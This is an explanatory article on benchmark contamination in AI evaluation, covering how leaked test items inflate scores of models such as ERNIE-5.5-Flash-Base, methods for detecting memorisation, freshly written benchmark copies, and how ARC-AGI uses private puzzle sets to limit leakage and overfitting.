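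Repeated sampling was a problem in a test on Flickr30k, where the model had to find the right caption for a photograph. Its first choice was correct for 45.6% of pictures with an identical copy in LAION and 36.0% of those without. Each figure averages ten random draws of 200 pictures. Results for the copied pictures varied less between draws, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points instead of 3.1, which Ramos and colleagues attribute to the model's familiarity with them. But the published percentages imply that there were only about 230 such pictures. Ten draws of 200 from a pool of 230 contain almost the same pictures each time, and that alone would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.3.

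Removing copies of test images from the pre-training data gives few-shot benchmarks only modest protection, because a model can learn to recognize a class such as school buses from other photographs. CLIP's developers searched for overlap with ImageNet and found no significant amount, yet CLIP scores 99.4% on miniImageNet from the class names.

### Remove the exposure or disclose it?

There is a reasonable case for leaving pre-trained models as they are. Someone who wants to sort photographs of cars or garden birds will use CLIP with all its training intact, so a score from a version with its knowledge of birds removed describes a model that nobody would choose. Ferragu and colleagues go further and suggest that meeting the same image in pre-training and in the test could be "a relatively realistic setup", given how much of the internet these models have seen. They mark the exposure in their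 results instead of removing it, using one symbol where overlap had a statistically significant effect on CLIP's score and another where no information is available.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues, who favour removal, accept part of this argument. They did not extend their method to COCO because its novel classes are so common that removing them from pre-training would make little sense. They suggest choosing rare classes as the novel ones instead.

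The argument is weaker for the test photographs themselves. A user's own pictures are usually new, so a score that benefits from remembered test pictures overstates how well the model will do for that user, even if pre-training will always include plenty of car photographs. Disclosing the pre-training also doesn't make an unequal comparison fair. If one method starts from CLIP and another has seen only miniImageNet's 64 training classes, the difference between their scores is weak evidence of which learns better from examples. Ferragu and colleagues make this point about their own results.

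Disclosure also depends on knowing what was in the training data. Outsiders could search LAION for copies of ImageNet photographs, but for the original CLIP they have only the developers' analysis. Half of the 12 datasets that Ferragu and colleagues used have a known or possible overlap, and for most of those six, outsiders cannot tell whether the overlap exists.

Even when the training data is secret, a model can be tested on the class names alone to show how much the examples add to its score. On Omniglot, whose handwritten characters have labels like "Tagalog character 1", CLIP scored 6.5% from the names and 69.0% from the examples. On Fungi, where the labels are scientific names of species, it scored 23.2% from the names and 59.4% from the examples. CLIP may well have seen some of these mushrooms in pre-training, but it needed the labelled pictures to tell them apart, which it did not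 need for miniImageNet classes such as school buses.

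## Language models that can recite the test set

Language models can sometimes write out test questions that are not in the prompt, which is more direct evidence of what they learned in pre-training than the scores researchers have to rely on for image models. In November 2026, researchers found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a newly released Chinese model, could write out 80% of a well-known arithmetic test, including the answers. It is harder to tell how much memorizing the test raised the model's score.

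### Older datasets and newer ones

Earlier evidence was indirect. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) tested 12 language models, including five versions of GPT-3, on 16 text-classification datasets released between 2009 and 2023. They knew roughly when the developers had collected each model's training data. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was already public by then, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset came out later.

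For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always answering with the most common label. Going by their published few-shot scores, models beat it in 91 of the 136 older pairs (67%) and 12 of the 56 newer ones (21%).

The gap between older and newer pairs is just as clear among the three latest GPT-3 versions, which beat the baseline in all 36 older pairs but only five of the 12 newer ones. This is evidence against the explanation that the newer pairs involve weaker models, which have older training data and so more datasets released after it.

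Another possible explanation is that newer datasets are harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models, then measured the accuracy of ordinary models trained on the labels of each remaining dataset. Accuracy had no relation to release year (R² = 0.001). The newer datasets therefore aren't harder to learn from plentiful labels, but they may still be harder to explain in a prompt. On a dataset of legal wills, one GPT-3 version scored 28%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 56%, so the model may have assigned the wrong meanings to the labels. The 12 newer pairs for the latest GPT-3 versions also come from only four datasets, so one or two awkward datasets can greatly affect the result.

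Li and Flanigan also considered whether later versions did better because of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They rejected this because scores rose from one version to the next on datasets from before 2021 and fell on those released since. This happened only when the prompt contained no solved examples. With solved examples, the average rose on both groups, by 8.3 points on the older datasets and 5.5 on the newer. On the four datasets released after the later version's training data was collected, it rose by only 0.7 points, which fits their explanation. But that average means little because changes on the four datasets ranged from −25 to +29 points.

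Among 51 newer pairs in which the model also couldn't produce examples of the task on request, only one beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin. The researchers take this as a sign that models rarely do well without leakage, but only seven of the 51 pairs involve the three latest GPT-3 versions. Most of the others involve early or small models that might have failed anyway.

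### Letting the model keep writing

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a more direct method. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if the prompt has five solved questions and one unsolved one, the model answers the last question and then, unless the software stops it, writes another question in the same style. The researchers turned off the usual stopping rules, let the model write up to a length limit, and searched the output for other questions from the same test.

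In one run, ERNIE answered an OpenBookQA question about saving money. OpenBookQA is a multiple-choice test of elementary science. ERNIE then wrote out the next 15 questions in order, and 14 of them matched the originals completely. After a programming problem, it wrote out the next four problems with their solutions, including the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

A test item counts as leaked only if a single generated item contains the complete question, all its options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For programming problems, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count. The researchers also exclude the current question and the solved examples.

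They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. These are the shares of leaked items on six of them:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
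| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model could hardly produce hundreds of these questions word for word without having trained on them. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the released model as having had no further training after pre-training on 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the leak must have happened in pre-training. It may have been accidental. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of language models, test items can enter the training data through web pages that quote them, artificial training data built from them, or public datasets that include the test portion. Since ERNIE reproduces items in test-set order, it probably trained on copies of the dataset files rather than on scattered quotations.

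Some matches are not good evidence of leakage. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has just been shown one twin can often produce the other. The four models matched between 12.6 and 14.4% of its items, and the researchers don't count these matches as evidence. DROP, a reading test, probably has a milder form of the same problem. It has several questions about each passage, and a model that has just been shown a report of an American football game could easily predict that another question is about who scored the first touchdown.

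The paper also looks for leakage in later training, using agents that work at a computer's command line. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that a hidden test would check, although the task didn't mention them. Any harmony textbook gives these ranges, so the model may have guessed them. A comparison across 63 tasks provides stronger evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules while working on nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge made those counts, and the researchers present them as signs of leakage, not proof.

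### From first place to last

To see how much each score depended on leaked items, the researchers calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score. They ran the benchmarks normally, then marked every leaked item wrong, even if the model had answered it correctly, and kept the total number of items the same. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four.

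The adjusted score is easy to misread as an estimate of ability. On GSM8K it is 17.21%, but a model can't score more than 19.9% if the other 80.1% of its answers count as wrong. The accuracy on the remaining items is

accuracy on unleaked items = adjusted score / (1 − leaked share)

which gives 17.21 / 0.199, or about 86%. In whole numbers, ERNIE solved 227 of roughly 263 unleaked problems. Its ordinary score was 91.2%, and on the leaked problems alone it was about 92%. So it got some 80 problems wrong even though it could write them out with the right answers.

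The same calculation for every benchmark gives a rough average with the leaked items left out:

| Model | Ordinary average | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | about 84.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | about 80.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | about 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | about 77.9 |

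ERNIE still leads by about four points when leaked items are excluded, so it falls to last place only because the adjusted score counts those items as failures. The adjusted score still shows how much of a result comes from items with no detected leak, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

The adjustment also overcounts leakage on WinoGrande and undercounts it on HumanEval+. More than a third of the small loss for DeepSeek and Hy3 comes from WinoGrande, whose matches aren't evidence of leakage. HumanEval+ uses the same 164 problems as HumanEval with stricter tests, and ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of them. But only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the reference solutions in HumanEval+ are often different. ERNIE's adjusted score is 3.66 on HumanEval and 78.66 on HumanEval+. If reproducing the question and its accompanying text were enough to count as leakage, ERNIE's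 adjusted average would be 62.94.

### Ability or missed leakage?

ERNIE's 86% on the GSM8K problems where the search found no leak may mean that it is good at arithmetic and would have scored nearly as well overall without the leak. Or the search may have missed some leaked problems, in which case the 86% is inflated too.

ERNIE's results on MATH-500 suggest ability rather than recitation. It scored 74.6%, ahead of Hy3's 69.2%, and the search found no complete matches for any model. ERNIE also scored 86% on unleaked GSM8K problems, close to the ordinary GSM8K scores of Hy3 (85.3%) and DeepSeek (84.2%), which had little leakage.

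But the search can miss leaked items. One wrong word in a long question prevents a match, and an item can't count unless the model reaches it before the length limit. MiMo probably also trained on many of the 43 HumanEval problems that it did not reproduce in full. It solved about 98% of them, and its lead over Hy3 on HumanEval was ten points. On MBPP, a similar programming test with almost no detected leakage, it scored 77.4%, only two points above Hy3.

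The leak seems to have raised ERNIE's score on GPQA. ERNIE answered about 76% of the 155 leaked questions correctly and 50% of the other 293. That 26-point gap is far too large to be chance. The other three models scored roughly 50% on the whole test (47.5 to 50.9%), so ERNIE's overall score of 59.2% looks about nine points too high. The leaked questions could be easier for another reason, such as being shorter. The other models' scores on the same 155 questions would show whether they are, but the paper doesn't give them.

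### Why failure to recite isn't proof

A model that recites nothing may still have trained on the test, as the researchers acknowledge about the zeros in their results. Their rule for counting a match makes the matches convincing but excludes paraphrases and translations, which developers' filters can also miss. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers searched the training data for sequences of eight words or tokens from each benchmark, and they acknowledge that this can't find reworded or translated items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even if a filter removes every copy, the data may still contain discussions of the questions, fragments of solutions and artificial examples derived from them.

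A model may also have been trained on examples without being able to reproduce them. Li and Flanigan found eight examples of a film-review task in the training data of Alpaca, an open model, but Alpaca couldn't produce examples of that task when they asked it to.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, leaked tests on purpose to measure the effect. They gave LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, extra training on different parts of the benchmarks:

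| Extra training data | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 13.0% |
| Training portions of all the benchmarks | 52.2% | 23.9% |
| The same, with the test prompts | 56.0% | 30.2% |
| The same, with the test questions and answers | 96.3% | 37.6% |

After training on every test question and answer, the model scored almost perfectly on multiple-choice MMLU but still got most GSM8K questions wrong, where it had to write out its reasoning. It therefore probably couldn't recite all the GSM8K questions it had trained on. Most of the gain on GSM8K came from the training portions and prompts, which contained no test questions, so a search for copies of test items would have missed it.

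Looser tests catch more memorization, but they also raise more false alarms, because a good guess can look like a partial memory. One method hides an answer option and asks the model to fill it in. With probes of this kind, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of MMLU questions but never recalled one word for word. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models filled in hidden options correctly far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but the researchers suspect that some new questions contain patterns that help a model guess.

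Methods for detecting test data in pre-training can give very different results. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), earlier searches for overlapping text flagged all seven models tested on the translation benchmark Flores, while a statistical method called STAMP flagged only 1.2% of model-language pairs.

### Freshly written copies

Another approach, which avoids having to find the leak, is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare scores on the two. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from a language model.

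The researchers designed the new test to match GSM8K closely. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers kept it only if the two answers agreed. They also discarded some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

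To compare the tests' difficulty, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so GSM1k seems slightly easier, if anything. But with so few people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 fewer problems on GSM1k to 1.1 more, so this check alone can't rule out that GSM1k is a little harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so GSM1k is probably not much harder in general, though it could be harder for weaker models. For a model that scores around 70%, a gap of less than about 3.6 points is within the margin of error, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence than a single model's result.

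A real drop still doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models with larger drops also gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K, as they would if they had memorised it. They found a fairly weak rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the *squared* correlation, but the main text and accompanying statistics suggest that it is the correlation itself.) One model with a large drop gave the text a fairly low probability. They suggest that its training may have included information about the solutions without the questions. Developers can also cause a drop by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a gap could equally come from imperfect matching or from learning the old test's conventions.

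A model whose score doesn't drop on new questions may still have trained on the old ones, because a strong model can do so and still solve new questions. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a noticeable drop, because they find it hard to believe that the company removed the test questions only from its largest model's data. If they are right, Mistral Large's old score was roughly accurate despite the leak. The same could be true of ERNIE on GSM8K, and testing it on a newly written version of the benchmark would be a good way to find out.

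The copy would have to be newer than GSM1k, though. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so the data used to pre-train a model in 2026 may include it too.

Mathematics competitions supply new problems every year, so nobody has to write a copy of an existing test. *MathArena* (2025) compares models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than the human results predicted, and one scored about 40% higher. But each year has only 30 problems, so for a model that solves half of them, the margin of error for the difference between years is about 25 points. Finding the same gap in many models doesn't make the evidence much stronger, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2024 set happened to suit language models better than people, all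 of the models would show the gap.

The researchers found eight of the 2025 problems online in similar form, even though the competition had only just taken place. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests base models on newly published text, likewise warns that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that models did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad than on newer ones, but that the effect was mixed or reversed on two other competitions.

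An easier option is to change existing problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025) does this with competition problems, and one base model's score fell by 38.5% while another's fell by only 2.6%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* runs a similar test on 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Altered tasks show whether a model can handle small changes. But a change can make a task harder, and a model may reason unreliably without having memorised anything, so these drops can't be attributed to leakage alone.

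### Why more runs don't help

Suppose a share ℓ of the test has leaked, and the model gets a fraction r of the leaked items right and a fraction a of the others. Its score is

score = ℓ × r + (1 − ℓ) × a

If the leaked items are no easier than the rest, the honest score would be a, so the leak adds

bias = ℓ × (r − a)

For ERNIE on GPQA, this bias is 0.346 × (76 − 50), or about 9 points. Averaging more runs doesn't reduce it. Building more few-shot tasks from the same 448 questions wouldn't either, because on average the same share of their questions would be leaked.

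*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sampled 50 answers to each competition problem but sensibly used the problem, rather than the answer, as the unit in its significance tests. It also added a more recent competition because of evidence that AIME 2024 had leaked.

Leakage can make a result look more reliable. ERNIE wrote four programs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and all 656 passed. Because the runs didn't vary, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though ERNIE could recite almost the whole test. Only questions that the model hasn't trained on can correct this, so some benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, keep part of their test private.

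## ARC-AGI: few-shot puzzles with private test sets

ARC-AGI is a collection of grid puzzles where the solver must work out a rule from a few solved examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, keeps the puzzles used for official scores secret, so a model should not be able to recite them as ERNIE recited arithmetic problems. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the best official score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 95.8% in November 2026. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of that rise, but models have become familiar with this kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize can't say how much that familiarity helps.

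### Each puzzle is a few-shot task

A puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. The solver must give each shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The answer must be right in every cell, and the solver gets two attempts.

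The solved pairs are the support set and the new grid is the query set. About two thirds of the candidate puzzles had a single test grid, and nearly all the others had two. The design is efficient under the variance formula from the language benchmarks because almost every extra test grid comes with a new task. Chollet and colleagues also compared the puzzles with one another and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve both.

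### Who can test on which puzzles

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists four sets:

| Set | Puzzles | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone can train systems on them |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone can test their own system |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize tests companies' models; competition entries get their provisional scores |
| Private | 120 | Competition entries get their final scores |

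The private set is the most secure. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs competition entries on machines without internet access, so the programs can read the puzzles but can't send them anywhere.

Models that run only on a company's own servers can't be tested this way, so ARC Prize has to send the puzzles there. The companies must agree not to keep the data, and ARC Prize leaves web search off because a search could expose a puzzle. Even so, it acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time", which is why it calls the set semi-private. The best-known models therefore get their scores on the less secure of the two hidden sets.

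The sets also need to be equally hard. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation puzzles were easier than the private ones, so a lower private score didn't necessarily mean that a system had overfitted to the public puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had 407 people try the candidate puzzles. They measured each puzzle's difficulty by the share of people who solved it completely, then divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point between the three evaluation sets. Only two to ten people attempted each puzzle, so the individual difficulty estimates are uncertain. Puzzles that are equally hard for people also may not be equally hard for a model.

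ARC Prize expects a system's scores on these sets to differ by less than one point if it isn't overfitted. It accepts a new score from an outside group only if the public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. That is stricter than 120 puzzles can support. For a system that solves half of all such puzzles, the difference between its scores on two random sets has a standard deviation of

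√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 6.5 points

A system that has not overfit would then fall outside the three-point range about 65% of the time, or about 30% of the time if its true accuracy were 95%. Matching the sets for difficulty should lower these figures somewhat, but probably not by enough to make the rule a reliable test of overfitting.

### How precise is 95.8%?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The score is almost certainly for the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test companies' models, and it corresponds to 115 of the 120 puzzles. In ARC Prize's tests, people averaged 66% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to its description of the dataset, *ARC AGI 2*.

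If the 120 puzzles are a random sample of puzzles of this kind, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.958 × 0.042 / 120) = 3.6 points

The symmetric formula gives an interval from 92.2% to 99.4%, but it is not very accurate this close to 100%. The Wilson interval, which suits such scores better, runs from 90.6% to 98.2%.

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so there is no published measure of how much the score would change on a second attempt. The ±3.6 margin covers chance in both the model's answers and the choice of puzzles, but it can't separate the two. If the model would fail the same five puzzles every time, a repeat would give 95.8% again. If it has the same small chance of failing each puzzle, repeats on these 120 would vary by the full ±3.6 points. A few more runs would show which case is closer to the truth.

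*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the more secure, private set of puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed 85%. Chen's score is 4.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but the margin of error for that difference is about 6 points. Chen's system ran offline on puzzles that ARC Prize doesn't send to AI companies, so leaks from company servers can't easily explain its score. Scoring above 90% is therefore possible without such a leak, although this doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra had no help from one.

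### New puzzles of a familiar kind

A model can have practised on thousands of similar puzzles even if it has never seen the private ones. Keeping the test set private doesn't stop the type of task from leaking, because the public puzzles reveal the format and style.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt presented each puzzle as grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC-AGI's puzzle viewers use those colours for 3 and 6, but nothing in the numbers themselves suggests them. Even a model that knew the ten colours, but not which number each stood for, would get both right by chance only one time in 90.

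So Gemini 3's training data almost certainly included ARC-AGI material. That material could all have been public, and the quotation doesn't show that any hidden puzzle leaked or how much the exposure helped. Chollet and colleagues believe it helps models solve the puzzles, but write that they can't measure the effect precisely or tell whether companies trained for the benchmark on purpose.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could go much further than the public puzzles:

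1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same kind.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, then repeat.

A model trained on millions of puzzles may have seen one so similar to a hidden test puzzle that it has little left to learn from the test puzzle's examples. Some competitors openly train in a similar way. The team that won in 2025 relied heavily on artificial puzzles, and also trained its model further on each test puzzle's solved examples.

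Practising is legitimate, since ARC Prize publishes 1,000 puzzles for that purpose. Familiarity with the puzzles also isn't enough for a high score. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without a separate reasoning stage still did poorly even on the easier first version in March 2026, though their training data presumably included the public puzzles too. A high score shows that a model can solve new puzzles of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that the model would learn an unfamiliar kind of problem equally well from three examples, which is closer to what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure.

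Researchers could estimate the effect by presenting the same rules in an unfamiliar form, such as letters on a hexagonal board. If models lost much more accuracy than people did, familiarity with the usual format would probably account for the difference.

### Should the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones?

The foundation responded by making its hidden tests unlike anything public. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Only 25 games are public, and the 55 semi-private and 55 private games are deliberately different from them.

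An early trial showed that software built around known games can transfer poorly to others. Researchers wrote supporting software, called a harness, after seeing three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but on another game it scored 0% either way.

The leading models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games in March, but by September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games.

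A drawback of making the sets different is that a gap between public and hidden scores no longer has a clear meaning. With matched sets, a much higher public score suggests overfitting to the public puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and accepts a difference of up to 15 points.

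ARC Prize also watches how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over time. If a model has an advantage on the public set from training on it, and that advantage shrinks, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked too. But the gap also shrinks when models get good at both sets, so on ARC-AGI-2 this warning sign is now almost useless for the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 115 out of 120 on the semi-private set, so its public score can be at most 4.2 percentage points higher, and even a perfect score would not be significantly better (p = 0.06).

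### What repeated submissions reveal

People can learn about a hidden test from its scores, even if they never see a puzzle. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that these competitions disclosed about 10,000 scores.

Each score reveals a little about the hidden puzzles. A submission is a program that reads them, so a team could make it fail on purpose whenever a grid is larger than 20 × 20. The drop in its score would show how many of the puzzles it normally solves have grids that large.

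Teams don't need to be trying to extract information for this to matter. A team that keeps every change that raises its score and drops every change that lowers it will gradually fit its program to those particular puzzles. Suppose ten versions of a program are equally good, and 20 of the 120 puzzles in a set are a coin toss for each version. The scores then have a standard deviation of

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 120 = 1.9 points

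The best of the ten will be about 2.9 points above their average through luck alone, just as with the best of ten seeds. On another set of puzzles, that advantage would disappear.

ARC-AGI-2 deals with this by using both hidden sets. During the competition, teams see only their semi-private scores. ARC Prize works out the final ranking from the private puzzles after entries close, so nobody can tune a program to the private scores during the contest. The 2025 competition had 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams (ARC Prize, 2025), so a single year may have disclosed more semi-private scores than the first version's private set did in four competitions. These provisional scores are therefore more likely than the final ones to be slightly too high. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports one provisional score, 87.22%, from the public leaderboard.

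Companies could tune their models in the same way if they could test as often as they liked. ARC Prize decides which models to test and tells companies not to treat its evaluations as a development tool.

### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders can't check a private puzzle for mistakes or unintended shortcuts. Such shortcuts were a problem in ARC-AGI-1. A later analysis of the 2020 competition found that the entries together had solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with programs that searched through huge numbers of possible rules. The winner had solved only 20%, so the leaderboard gave little indication of how many puzzles brute force could solve. ARC Prize removed the puzzles solved in that competition from the evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2.

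For ARC-AGI-2, outsiders have to rely on ARC Prize's human tests and its academic panel. Under ARC Prize's policy, the panel reviews the testing methods but not every result.

Hidden sets also become less reliable with use, and ARC Prize plans a new version about every year. The people who tested ARC-AGI-2 received $115 to $150 per session, so the 515 sessions cost about $59,000 to $77,000 before bonuses for correct answers. A well-funded organisation can afford that, but it is a lot for a small research group, and it doesn't include the work of designing the puzzles.

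Scores on a new version of ARC-AGI also aren't comparable with scores on the old one. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second at the same setting. Tracking progress across versions therefore requires running the same models on both, and each test of a company's model on the hidden puzzles exposes those puzzles again.
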